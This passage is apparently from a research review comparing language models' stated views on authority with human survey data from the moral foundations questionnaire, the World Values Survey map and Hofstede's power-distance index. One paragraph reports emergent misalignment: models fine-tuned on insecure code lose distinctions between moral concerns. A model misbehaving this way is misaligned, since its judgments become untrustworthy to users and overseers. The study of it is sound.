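Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, provide a partial check with a different instrument. Their main subject was role-play, but they also gave the MFQ-30 to 15 models without any role, asking each question separately, ten times. Their models are slightly newer on average and include Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4. The table below shows some of their scores on the scale from 0 to 5, alongside the human averages reported by Duan and colleagues, converted to the same scale.

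| Respondent | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Relative weight of authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.37 | 3.42 | 2.67 | 2.75 | −0.64 |
| Average of 15 models | 4.11 | 4.41 | 2.53 | 2.55 | −1.71 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 4.57 | 4.72 | 2.95 | 3.20 | −1.45 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.25 | 4.55 | 1.42 | 1.60 | −2.80 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 3.85 | 3.95 | 3.65 | 3.13 | −0.77 |

The average model scores 0.2 points below people on authority and 0.14 below them on loyalty, but 0.74 above them on care and 0.99 above them on fairness. The authority and loyalty gaps are small compared with the spread among people (a standard deviation of about 0.7 for each). Models look more liberal than people on this questionnaire mostly because they strongly endorse care and fairness, not because they reject authority. Gemma 4 showed the same pattern in Andersen and Dichas's Norwegian study, scoring about six points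 above people on care and fairness (on a scale from 6 to 36) but close to them on authority and loyalty.

The vignette results were less favourable to authority and loyalty, both of which scored below the human level in absolute terms. The human samples could account for part of the difference, and Kirgis, citing earlier work, notes that models also answer the two instruments inconsistently. But the finding that models give authority less relative weight than people do is safer, because it appears on both instruments.

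Individual models vary widely. DeepSeek V3 endorses authority more than people do, while GPT-4.1 endorses it much less. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 2.00 on care, loyalty and authority. The procedure may explain these identical scores, since such round averages are consistent with a model giving usable ratings for only a few items.

The scores from Costa and colleagues partly support the drift that Kirgis reported. In five of the seven series of related models, the larger or newer model had the lower authority score. The fall is steepest within GPT-4.1, from 3.13 for Nano to 2.32 for Mini and 1.60 for the full model. Authority rose in the Gemini and Grok series. The relative weight of authority fell clearly in only three series (DeepSeek, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1). Many of these differences are within the margin of error, so a general drift is plausible but far from established. Such a drift also contrasts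 with the findings on GPT-3, where the large DaVinci2 was closer to people than the small Curie and Babbage. Those small models may have been too weak to answer sensibly. If so, greater capability would first bring a model closer to people and later move it away.

### Tests from 2026

Loyalty and authority mostly rank low in newer tests, but these tests have no human baseline like the one Kirgis used. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) queried GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick between January and April 2026. They paired vignettes about violations of different principles and asked which violation was worse. They tested seven principles, splitting care into physical and emotional care and adding liberty. Each model judged every pair of principles at six levels of severity and in both orders, giving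 60 sets of choices across the five models.

The choices were consistent enough to produce a ranking in 36 of the 60 sets. Authority and loyalty were the bottom two in 20 of those 36 rankings, compared with one in every 21 expected by chance. Physical care ranked first or second in 28 of the 36. When the researchers averaged each model's choices, four of the five models ranked loyalty last and authority fifth or sixth.

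This evidence is weaker because human raters had judged the physical-care scenes more severe than the loyalty scenes at every level, so a model that responds only to severity would also put loyalty low. Most people in a similar experiment put loyalty last. The rankings were also fragile, since reversing the order of the two scenes changed the ranking, or how the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Wasson and colleagues turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which may have affected the results, because models sometimes reach different conclusions when they reason first.

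*Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) found the opposite pattern for authority. Ten models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5, compared short descriptions of acts without seeing which foundation each belonged to. Authority acts had the highest scores in eight of the models, and sanctity acts had the lowest in all ten.

The result may depend more on the acts than on the foundations they represent. Human annotators agreed with the original foundation label for 198 of the 229 acts, so about one in seven arguably had the wrong label. The researchers also graded the intensity of each act by criteria that include the harm or benefit it causes and the number of people it affects. An authority act with a high grade could therefore owe its score to the care foundation. Still, the study gives reason not to treat low authority scores as a fixed property of language models,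 because a different choice of examples can apparently reverse them.

### Authority on condition that it is legitimate

Ratings don't show why a model puts authority below care. In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025) asked eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to rank the five foundations by ethical importance and explain their answers.

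All eight models ranked care and fairness in the top two places and purity last. Authority came third for Claude and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and fourth for the other six. The models typically described authority as valuable when it is legitimate and dangerous when obedience suppresses independent judgment. They praised loyalty for sustaining cooperation, but not when it protects wrongdoing. To justify the ranking, they argued that everyone has reason to prevent harm, while loyalty, authority and purity depend more on particular groups and traditions.

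A ranking gives the order of the foundations but not the distance between them. A model that considers authority almost as important as care could rank it fourth, and so could a model that considers it nearly worthless. The explanations suggest that the models were closer to the first view, since they accepted authority as a value and then set limits on it.

This conditional view might also explain some middling scores on the MFQ-30. The statement about children doesn't specify whether the authority is a fair teacher or a violent stepfather. The scale has no "it depends" option, so a model that endorses only legitimate authority might choose a number near the middle. Costa and colleagues found an average authority score of 2.55 out of 5, almost exactly in the middle, but a model that avoids taking sides would produce the same score.

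The models' judgments in a concrete dilemma were consistent with their explanations. Neuman and colleagues asked whether a man named Heinz should steal a drug he can't afford to save his wife. When pressed, all eight models said the theft was justified. The case is easy because the drug is certain to work, the price is exploitative and Heinz has tried every lawful alternative. It shows that the models put saving a life above obeying the law, but not how they would decide if the authority had a stronger claim. The explanations are also generated text, and Neuman and colleagues caution that they don't directly measure how a model arrives at its answer.

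### Where the liberal lean could come from

Researchers have proposed three main explanations for the high weight models give to care and fairness. Models may learn it from pretraining text, developers may add it in post-training, or it may be a side effect of efforts to prevent harmful output. The third explanation is a special case of the second, but it supports a more specific prediction because it identifies what developers were trying to achieve.

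Some evidence suggests that models' political leanings come from their training text. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) finds that left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in all the datasets it examines. For OLMo 3, whose training data is open, it also compares the political stances in that data with the model's stances on the same policy issues. The correlation was already 0.91 in the base model and rose only to 0.96 after the first stage of post-training. The paper concludes that the model's stances largely match its training data before post-training begins.

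That conclusion is reasonable for the pattern across issues, but a correlation can't detect a uniform shift. If post-training moved the model's stance on every issue equally far to the left, the correlation with the data would not change. Post-training could therefore still affect how far the model leans overall, which is what a low authority score would reflect.

Training text could also explain why models' answers drift as they become more capable. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) observes that left-leaning answers seem to become more common as models get larger, and suggests that larger models more fully pick up subtle ideological patterns in their training text. But larger models from the same developer may also receive different post-training, so the trend may not be due to size alone.

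Kirgis cites the clustering of models by developer as evidence that the differences come from post-training, since developers presumably train on much of the same public text but make different choices afterwards. The scores from Costa and colleagues complicate this argument. OpenAI's five models alone ranged from 1.60 to 3.18 on authority, almost the full range of all 15 models, so any approach to post-training these models share doesn't give them similar authority scores.

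Studies that compare a model before and after additional training provide more direct evidence, although none isolates the cause of low authority scores. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) examines how models judge geopolitical conflicts, such as whose military action was justified, and traces their bias to post-training rather than to the text they were first trained on. However, bias between countries could have a different origin from views about the authority of parents and bosses.

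In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) gave the moral foundations questionnaire to GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5. All four began with the familiar profile, scoring higher on care and fairness than on authority and purity. After further training on insecure code, the lower scores rose towards the top of the scale in most of the models, and the differences between foundations shrank. Training material with no obvious lesson about authority can therefore raise an authority score considerably, and the rise is unlikely to reflect a new respect for tradition. Costa and Vicente interpret the change as a loss of distinctions between moral concerns, which again makes a flat profile look more like a malfunction than a conservative outlook.

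The third explanation, harm avoidance, has some intuitive appeal. A developer that penalizes cruel or discriminatory answers rewards care and fairness, but has no equally strong reason to reward deference. The models in Neuman and colleagues' study commonly ranked purity last on the ground that people can use it to stigmatize outsiders, which is an argument about harm. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) goes further, arguing that aligning models with human values inevitably produces a left lean.

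One of Kirgis's results counts against the simplest version of this explanation. If a developer's models rated care violations more harshly, they also tended to rate authority and sanctity violations more harshly. He attributes this to a general concern with toxic output. If he is right, harm avoidance makes models' ratings harsher in general, which would explain the high ratings for care but would also raise those for authority. Something else would have to explain why models rate authority and loyalty lower than humans do.

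An experiment could separate the explanations by post-training copies of one base model, varying only how strongly the training rewards harmlessness, and giving every version the same authority items. Even then, the questionnaire might not measure the effect reliably. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) compares base models with their post-trained versions, using a questionnaire on general human values and a separate profile of the values each model shows. Post-training consistently changed the separate profiles, but the questionnaire scores did not consistently change in the same way. If the MFQ-30 has the same weakness, post-training could change how a model treats authority without a matching change in its authority score.

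## The World Values Survey: respect for authority and the cultural map

Researchers who give language models the World Values Survey seldom report the answer about respect for authority by itself. They usually combine it with nine other answers to place the model on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel developed to compare countries. Most models land on the same side as rich Western countries on one of the map's two axes, and this is some of the best-known evidence that they have Western values. Both authority questions count towards the other axis, on which models differ from each other.

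### Ten questions, two axes

The horizontal axis runs from survival values on the left, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values on the right, such as tolerance, trust and political participation. The vertical axis runs from traditional values at the bottom to secular-rational values at the top. Each question counts mainly towards one axis. The table lists the questions and their *loadings*, which Johnson reproduces from the survey's organisers. A loading is roughly the correlation between people's answers to a question and their positions on the axis.

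| Question | Axis | Loading |
|---|---|---|
| How important is God in your life? | Traditional to secular | 0.70 |
| Which qualities should children learn at home? (autonomy index) | Traditional to secular | 0.61 |
| Is abortion justifiable? | Traditional to secular | 0.61 |
| How proud are you of your nationality? | Traditional to secular | 0.60 |
| Would greater respect for authority be good or bad? | Traditional to secular | 0.51 |
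| How happy are you? | Survival to self-expression | 0.59 |
| What should the country's main aims be? | Survival to self-expression | 0.59 |
| Is homosexuality justifiable? | Survival to self-expression | 0.58 |
| Have you signed a petition, or might you? | Survival to self-expression | 0.54 |
| Can most people be trusted? | Survival to self-expression | 0.44 |

The question about respect for authority (E018 in the survey's data) has three answers, scored 1 for "good thing", 2 for "don't mind" and 3 for "bad thing". The autonomy index (Y003) uses four of the eleven qualities on the survey's list of things children can learn at home, and sets obedience and religious faith against independence and determination. Someone who picks independence and determination but neither obedience nor faith gets the most autonomous score. The other seven qualities don't count, so a person who picks good manners,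 hard work, responsibility, tolerance and unselfishness gets the same middle score as someone who picks obedience and independence.

The question about the country's aims also touches on authority, because one of its four options is "maintaining order in the nation". However, the question counts towards the horizontal axis, where the opposite of order is free speech and more say for the people.

To turn the answers into coordinates, Tao and colleagues first standardised each one by subtracting the human average and dividing by the standard deviation, so that a question with ten options would not outweigh one with two. They then ran a *principal component analysis* on 393,536 survey responses. This method finds the weighted sum of the ten answers that varies most between people, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. Finally,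 they used varimax rotation to turn the axes so that each question counts mostly towards one of them.

A model's answers go through the same standardisation and the same weights. The result is two component scores, PC1 and PC2, which a published formula converts to map units:

x = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38

y = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01

A model with a PC1 of 1 and a PC2 of 0.5 would therefore be at (2.19, 0.80). The formula only converts the scores to the scale of the published map, whose units have no meaning of their own.

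The two components explain 39% of the variation between individuals in Tao and colleagues' data, and 71% of the variation between societies according to Inglehart, whom Johnson quotes. Societies are easier to summarise because individual differences cancel out in an average, but this complicates comparing a model with a country. If half a country's people answer 1 on a ten-point scale and half answer 10, the country's average falls in the middle. A model that always answers 10 can land beyond every country on the map without being more extreme than millions of real people. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* shows this effect with 93,312 invented characters, whose positions spread over a much wider area than those of real countries.

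### What a position reveals about authority

*Exploring the Unknown* (2011) lists deference to authority among the things that traditional societies emphasize, but a model's height on the map is not a reliable measure of its attitude to authority. The question about respect for authority has the lowest loading of the five on the vertical axis. Suppose a model answers all five questions one standard deviation to the secular side of the human average. If we use the loadings as weights (a simplification), its total is 3.03. A second model that gives the same answers, except that it is one standard deviation *in favour* of more respect for authority, has a total of 2.01. That is a third lower but still firmly on the secular side, so the map would not show that the two models disagree about authority.

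Johnson worked with Google's PaLM in 2022 and found that it favoured "not justifiable" on abortion, a traditional answer. PaLM's other answers still placed it on the secular side of the cultural map.

We can't learn much about a model's view of authority from the country nearest to it on the cultural map either, because attitudes to authority vary among Western countries. In the survey figures from the first section, Americans were more than twice as likely as Swedes to call greater respect for authority a good thing, so a model with "Western" values could agree with either group.

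### Placements of models from 2022 to 2024

PaLM's nearest neighbours on the map were Spain and Luxembourg, although on individual questions about religion and abortion it was often closest to the United States. Its exact position depended on how Johnson asked the questions. The reasons for this are also relevant to the Western lean in general.

Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Which Humans?*, used 262 variables from the survey, far more than the ten map questions. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question from OpenAI's GPT and compared them with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations. GPT's answers were closest to those from the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group that included Canada, Britain, Australia and Germany. Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the furthest away.

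Their main result was that GPT's answers tracked a nation's average answers less closely the greater that nation's cultural distance from the United States, with a correlation of −0.70 across the 49 nations that had a distance score. The similarity was also correlated at 0.85 with income per head, so GPT's answers may resemble those of rich countries as much as those of Western ones. Even the nations closest to GPT are close only relative to other nations, because GPT was an outlier compared with every human population on some of the components in their data.

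Tao and colleagues placed five GPT models, released between 2020 and 2024, on the cultural map with 107 countries and territories. All five models were on the self-expression side, at similar distances from the centre. GPT-4o was 0.20 map units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan, and GPT-3.5-turbo was 0.24 from Sweden and 5.14 from Jordan. In a separate test, they asked the models to answer as nationals of each country.

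The models' positions on the vertical axis, which includes authority, were less consistent, even though they all came from one company. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o were more secular, GPT-4-turbo was more traditional, and GPT-3 and GPT-4 were close to the global average, with no trend over time.

### Twelve models and thirty prompts

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tested open models and varied the prompts more, as Tao and colleagues had called for. They put the ten questions to three commercial models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6) and nine open models with at most 8 billion parameters. Four of the open models came from China, and a fifth, AceGPT, came from a Saudi-Chinese project aimed at Arabic speakers. They compared the models' answers with those of people in the 88 countries that had complete data on all ten questions.

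They reused the earlier study's ten descriptions of the respondent and wrote each in three tones, making 30 prompts. The neutral tone announces the survey question. The friendly tone adds phrases like "We'd love to hear your genuine perspective". The tone they call combative is brisk rather than hostile, and tells the model to answer "directly and decisively". The table below gives the average positions in the neutral tone, from most secular to most traditional.

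| Model | Survival to self-expression (x) | Traditional to secular (y) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.81 | 3.96 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.72 | 3.77 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.88 | 2.11 |
| Yi-6B | 3.28 | 0.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.28 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o | 3.66 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.38 | −0.60 |
| Phi3-Mini | 3.00 | −1.16 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.66 | −1.51 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.05 | −1.72 |

All ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place on the cultural map are in its self-expression half. On the vertical axis, six are on the secular side and four on the traditional side, and the Qwen2.5 models alone range from −0.60 to 3.96. Llama 3.1 8B and AceGPT could not be placed because each left at least one of the ten required questions unanswered.

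Changing the tone alone shifted Mistral's position by up to 2.41 map units and Qwen2.5-3B's by only 0.11. Nguyen and Ahmad point out that Mistral's shift is comparable to the distances between countries. On average, both the friendly and the combative tone pushed models towards self-expression and secular values, and the combative tone raised them by 0.51 on the vertical axis.

One question may explain much of that extreme case. Mistral gave a usable answer about the importance of God on only 18 of the 30 prompts, and those answers had a standard deviation of 3.74 on a ten-point scale. This question has the highest loading on the map, so a model whose answers vary between the two ends of the scale will also shift position on the map. The average shift in the panel is a better guide to the usual effect of tone.

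Map units may also differ between the two studies, because Nguyen and Ahmad computed their components from country averages, while Tao and colleagues used individual responses. GPT-4o's position of (3.66, 0.18) is close to the (3.35, 0.50) that Nguyen and Ahmad take from the earlier work, but the difference in method makes this a looser replication than it appears.

### Noise and signal

Nguyen and Ahmad's main contribution is a way to check whether a model's answer is steady enough to interpret. For each model *m* and question *q*, they calculate a *noise-to-signal ratio*:

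NSR(m, q) = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

All three terms are standard deviations. σ_seed is the variation when the model answers the same prompt ten times, σ_prompt is the variation across the 30 prompts, and σ_culture is the variation between the models' average answers. If the ratio is above 1, the model's inconsistency is larger than the typical difference between models.

Microsoft's Phi3-Mini gave answers on respect for authority, scored from 1 to 3, that varied by 0.71 across repeats and by 0.57 across prompts. σ_culture for this question is 0.59, so the ratio is (0.71 + 0.57) / 0.59, or about 2.2. A researcher who asked Phi3-Mini once would learn very little about whether it favours authority more than other models do.

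The ratio exceeded 1 for 49 (42%) of the 117 model-question pairs with enough answers to calculate it. Questions about abortion and the country's aims were the noisiest. The commercial models were steadier overall, but GPT-4o's ratio exceeded 1 on six of the ten questions, compared with two for the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Nguyen and Ahmad suggest that GPT-4o may hedge or reformat its answers more, though they have no direct evidence for this.

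These results are a good reason to distrust a single answer from a single prompt. They do less to weaken the claim that models lean towards Western values, because σ_culture, despite its name, measures the spread between models and uses no data from any country. If all 12 models rated homosexuality as almost always justifiable, the spread between them would be tiny, so even slight inconsistency would push the ratio above 1 and flag the question as unreliable. Researchers could still safely conclude that the models were more tolerant than the average Jordanian. The ratio tests whether researchers can tell one model from another. To compare a model with a country, they would need to measure the noise in the model's answers against the gap between those answers and the country's.

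Adding the two noise terms also makes the problem look somewhat bigger. Independent errors partly cancel out, so statisticians normally square them, add the squares and take the square root. Qwen2.5-7B's answers about happiness varied by 0.48 across repeats and 0.26 across prompts, and σ_culture is again 0.59. Adding the terms gives a ratio of about 1.25, but combining them as independent errors gives 0.93, which passes. Nguyen and Ahmad acknowledge that their version is an upper bound and call it conservative. It is conservative about declaring an answer steady, which means it declares more answers unreliable. Applied to their published figures, the standard method still leaves 37 pairs (32%) above 1, compared with 49 under their method.

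A ratio above 1 also describes a single answer, whereas the positions in the table are averages over ten prompts. If the variation between prompts were random, averaging ten of them would shrink it to about a third. Tao and colleagues' averaging is therefore a partial remedy, but it can't remove the effect of tone, because all ten prompts used the same tone.

Nguyen and Ahmad recommend leaving out any question with a ratio above 1 when drawing conclusions about culture, which removes four questions for the median model. The advice makes sense for single questions, but it would make the map unusable for most models, because placing a model on it requires all ten answers. Nguyen and Ahmad also caution that a low ratio shows reliability, not validity.

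### The answers on authority

The two authority questions were among the steadiest. Respect for authority had the second-lowest median ratio, at 0.42, after the autonomy index at 0.00.

The models split on respect for authority, which the median does not show. GPT-4o-mini, Mistral and Qwen2.5-3B did not change their answers at all, and Gemma2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B varied about as much as if one answer in thirty had differed. Four other models, including GPT-4o, had ratios of at least 1.70, high enough to stay above 1 however the noise terms are combined. AceGPT scored a perfect 0.00, but only on its usable answers, which it gave on just 15 of the 30 prompts and in 3 of the 10 repeats.

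Seven of the 12 models showed no variation in their autonomy index scores. This may be partly because only four of the 11 qualities count toward the index, so a model could replace hard work with thrift, or imagination with good manners, without changing its score.

Nguyen and Ahmad's tables list the variation in the answers, so they don't show which way a model leans. A model that always calls more respect for authority a good thing has the same ratio as one that always calls it a bad thing. The spread between models on this question is 0.59, slightly more than if half the models had said "good" and the other half "don't mind". The models evidently don't share a view on whether society needs more respect for authority. On the autonomy index the spread is only 0.36, so they agree more closely about obedience and independence in children.

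*More biases of AI models* (Why Evolution Is True, 2026) reports that The Economist gave the survey to 25 frontier models in June 2026, and also to Talkie, a model trained only on text from before 1931. Talkie's answers supported law and order more strongly than those of any frontier model. This hints that frontier models may favor authority less, but Talkie is an unusual comparison, and scoring below it doesn't show that they reject authority.

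### Why models lean towards self-expression

Most of the models that The Economist tested were both secular and self-expressive. *Culturally Grounded Personas* found the same for gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, when it answered without an invented character. There are exceptions on the vertical axis, which runs from traditional to secular values. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was high on self-expression but more traditional than nearly all countries, according to Why Evolution Is True. Tunguz (2026), an investor who also discusses The Economist's results, notes that two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were far apart. The lean that needs explaining is therefore mainly the one toward self-expression, on the horizontal axis.

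Atari and colleagues attribute the WEIRD slant in models' answers to training text, which they sum up as "WEIRD in, WEIRD out". People in poorer countries are less likely to be online, and English is heavily overrepresented in the text that developers collect. Talkie supports the general idea that models absorb the values of their text, since it also answered that God is extremely important and that it is very proud to be British. Why Evolution Is True describes further evidence from Hannah Waight and her colleagues, who asked GPT-3.5 and other models political questions in 38 languages. The less free a country's press, the more the answers in its language favoured its government, compared with the answers in English.

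Some models made for other populations still lean Western, which suggests that training text is not the whole explanation. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) finds that US values persist in Chinese models, and Nguyen and Ahmad report that all three Qwen2.5 models are well inside the self-expression half of the map. They conclude that the Western lean comes less from training data than from how researchers have given the survey to models.

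The Qwen models are weak evidence for that conclusion. A Chinese developer can train on large amounts of English text, so the company's nationality is a poor proxy for the composition of its data. Nguyen and Ahmad also look mainly at the horizontal axis. On the vertical axis, the two smaller Qwen models are extremely secular, the direction in which East Asian countries lie, but Qwen2.5-7B is slightly traditional, so the family as a whole supports neither side.

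AceGPT should have been a better test, because its developers trained it further on Arabic text to serve Arabic speakers. It could not be placed on the cultural map because it gave no usable answer about national pride on any of the 30 prompts. The question is odd for a model, which has no nationality. *World Value Survey Data*, a University of Denver page, shows that interviewers name the respondent's nationality, as in being proud "to be French", while the models were asked about "your nationality".

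As an illustration, Nguyen and Ahmad filled the gap with the midpoint of the scale. This placed AceGPT at about (0.5, 1.5), near East Asian and eastern European countries and far from any in the Middle East. They treat this as evidence against the training-text explanation, but warn that the position is not a valid measurement. The evidence is very weak because AceGPT answered the question about God on only 4 of 30 prompts and the one about abortion on 9. Its answers on abortion also varied widely, with a ratio of 5.56, the highest in the study. In addition, the model was trained on the Arabic text after earlier training that could still dominate its answers, and all the questions were in English.

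Some of the missing answers depended on the sampling temperature. Nguyen and Ahmad ran the 30 prompts at temperature 0. When they repeated one prompt ten times at temperature 1, AceGPT gave five usable answers about national pride, and Llama gave three about homosexuality, another question it had never answered at temperature 0. A different temperature might therefore have put AceGPT on the map, but not Llama, which gave no usable answer about abortion at either temperature.

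Post-training could also explain where models fall on the map. Tao and colleagues suggest that human feedback made GPT-3.5-turbo more secular than GPT-3, and that additional training signals made GPT-4 less secular again. They present this as speculation, since OpenAI has published little about how it trained the later models. Tunguz argues from The Economist's map that training and alignment choices predict a model's position better than the laboratory it comes from, because the two DeepSeek models are far apart and Google's Gemini is close to Qwen. But he infers those choices from the models' positions, and two models from the same company could differ for reasons other than post-training.

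Nguyen and Ahmad are probably right that the instrument contributes, but random noise can't be the reason, because noise would scatter models over both halves of the map and all ten landed in one half. The instrument would need a consistent bias, and a preference for upbeat answers would produce one. Saying that one is happy, trusts people, might sign a petition and has no objection to homosexuality each moves a respondent to the right. Upbeat answers mostly move a respondent down the vertical axis, as when they say that God is very important, that they are proud of their nationality and that more respect for authority would be a good thing. A model that prefers upbeat answers would therefore end up at the bottom right, where GPT-4o-mini, Mistral, Phi3-Mini and Qwen2.5-7B are. In *Culturally Grounded Personas*, the characters who were very happy and trusting were concentrated in the same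 corner.

Johnson's work on PaLM is dated, but it directly tests how much upbeat answering affects a model's position on the map. She found that PaLM preferred positive options such as "very important" whatever the question, and corrected for this by dividing each option's probability by the model's baseline preference for it. The correction moved the 62-billion-parameter version from 0.72 to 0.64 on self-expression and from 0.59 to 0.78 on the secular axis. Both shifts are what one would expect if upbeat answering had been pushing the model away from secular values and toward self-expression. PaLM stayed on the self-expression side after the correction, so upbeat answering accounted for only part of its lean.

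This bias also can't easily explain why GPT's answers to 262 varied questions resembled those of Americans more than those of Pakistanis, so training text is the likelier source of the broad Western pattern. On the authority question, "a good thing" is the upbeat answer, so the bias may have led some models to overstate their support for authority, which is the opposite of what people usually worry about.

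## Power distance: Hofstede's index applied to models

Hofstede's power-distance index uses only four survey questions, all about bosses and the people who work for them. Researchers have given these questions to language models mainly to see whether the models' answers are closer to those of Americans or of people in countries with higher scores, such as China.

The index began with a staff survey at IBM around 1970. For his 1980 book, Hofstede compared employees in seven occupational groups across 40 of the company's national subsidiaries. They worked for the same employer in similar jobs, so he could attribute differences in their answers to nationality. Gerlach and Eriksson point out in *Measuring Cultural Dimensions* (2021) that IBM had not written the questionnaire to compare cultures, and that Hofstede selected the items for his dimensions afterwards. Some samples were also small.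 The original score for the Arabic-speaking countries, for example, comes from 141 employees in seven countries.

Most studies of language models use a later version of the survey. Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module 2013 Questionnaire* (2013) has 24 questions about values, and these four make up the power-distance index:

| Item | Question | Scale | Answers that raise the index |
|---|---|---|---|
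| 02 | In an ideal job, how important is a boss you can respect? | 1 (utmost importance) to 5 (very little or none) | More important |
| 07 | In an ideal job, how important is it that your boss consults you about your work? | 1 (utmost importance) to 5 (very little or none) | Less important |
| 20 | How often, in your experience, are subordinates afraid to contradict their boss? | 1 (never) to 5 (always) | More often |
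| 23 | Should organizations avoid giving a subordinate two bosses at all cost? | 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree) | Agreement |

The formula uses a group's average answer to each question, so m07 is the average for item 07:

PDI = 35(m07 − m02) + 25(m20 − m23) + C

The researcher chooses the constant C. Suppose a group averages 2 on both questions about the ideal job and 3 on the other two. Both differences are zero, so the index equals C. If the average for consultation then moves from 2 ("very important") to 3 ("of moderate importance"), the index rises by 35 points. If the average for fear moves from 3 ("sometimes") to 4 ("usually") instead, the index rises by 25.

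A one-point change in the average answer to a single question moves the index by 35 or 25 points, depending on the question. Either covers most of the distance between the United States, whose published score is 40 in AFS-USA's *Hofstede's Dimensions of Culture*, and China, whose score is 80. In a survey of 50 people, one person who changes an answer by a point moves the index by only 0.7 or 0.5 points. But a model that gives the same answer in every run moves the average by a full point when it switches to the next option.

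### The first attempts

Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein (2022), in *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values*, tested three models that fill in missing words. They turned each survey question into a sentence with a gap and compared how likely the model was to fill it with, for example, "important" or "unimportant". They did this in 13 languages, each representing one country. The resulting power-distance scores barely matched the published ones, with rank correlations of 0.25, 0.16 and −0.11, none of them statistically significant. The models' scores correlated more strongly with each other (0.44 to 0.68), perhaps because the models had learned a common pattern from their training text or because the translated sentences skewed all their scores in the same direction.

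Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Cross-Cultural Alignment between ChatGPT and Human Societies*, asked an early ChatGPT about average people in five countries. With C set to zero, China scored 37.5 when the English prompt began "For an average Chinese", −37.5 when it referred to the Chinese cultural setting instead, and 90 when the prompt was in Chinese. These scores span 127.5 points, more than three times the published gap between China and the United States. China scored 20 points above the United States with one English prompt and 75 points below it with the other.

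Masoud and colleagues avoided the problem of the constant by comparing only rankings. They checked whether Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 put the United States, China and the Arab countries in the same order as the published scores, using a correlation that is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse. When they told the models to answer as someone from each place, the power-distance correlations were −1.00 for Llama 2, 0.00 for GPT-3.5 and −0.33 for GPT-4. When they named no nationality and varied the language instead, the correlations were −0.33 for GPT-3.5 and −0.82 for GPT-4. None of the five results was positive, but three places have only six possible orders, so a perfect reversal would happen by chance one time in six. The translations, which Masoud and colleagues took from Hofstede's official website, could also have contributed to the differences between languages. The website posts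 volunteers' translations "without quality control", according to Geert Hofstede BV's *VSM 2013*.

### Two larger studies from December 2025

Luther and Brown published two studies that meet Hofstede's minimum requirements for the number of respondents and groups, at least if each run of a model counts as a respondent. All the models in them have since had successors. In *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, Luther and Brown gave the 24 questions to six models in English and Simplified Chinese. The prompt told the model that it was an average person, an average person from the United States, or an average person from China. With 20 runs of each combination, this came to 17,280 prompts. These are the power-distance scores:

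| Model | English, no country | English, US | English, China | Chinese, no country | Chinese, US | Chinese, China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 57.5 | 48.5 | 48.3 | 0.0 | 20.5 | 15.8 |
| GPT-4o | 36.8 | 38.0 | 82.8 | 65.3 | 66.0 | 78.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.3 | 17.5 | 100.0 | 93.0 | 94.3 | 96.5 |
| GPT-5 | 22.5 | 5.8 | 85.5 | 10.8 | 7.3 | 44.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 32.5 | 32.5 | 28.3 | 39.5 | 25.5 | 50.0 |
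| DeepSeek V3.1 | 43.0 | 13.3 | 34.5 | 30.3 | 25.0 | 25.5 |

Luther and Brown conclude from all six of Hofstede's dimensions that the models, including the two from the Chinese company DeepSeek, favour the United States. The power-distance scores in the first column fit that conclusion, since all six are closer to the United States' score of 40 than to China's 80. The scores in the other columns vary much more. Naming China in the English prompt raised the scores of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 by 46 to 89 points but slightly lowered those of the other three. Switching to Chinese without naming a country raised GPT-4.1's score by about 82 points and lowered GPT-4's by 57.5.

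Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, used only English but included more countries and ran each combination 50 times. They gave the questions to eight models, for a total of 67,200 prompts. The last row below shows the published human scores, which can be calculated from the distances the study reports.

| Model | No country | US | France | Japan | Iran | India | China |
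|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 58.0 | 51.9 | 26.0 | 48.7 | 66.6 | 75.7 | 52.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 35.1 | 33.6 | 17.6 | 89.0 | 67.6 | 66.1 | 101.6 |
| GPT-5 | 14.1 | 10.0 | 56.7 | 84.0 | 101.2 | 93.8 | 87.7 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 16.6 | 47.4 | −1.6 | 66.7 | 41.6 | 32.1 | 38.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 40.1 | 25.6 | 24.8 | 47.4 | 42.6 | 53.7 | 36.5 |
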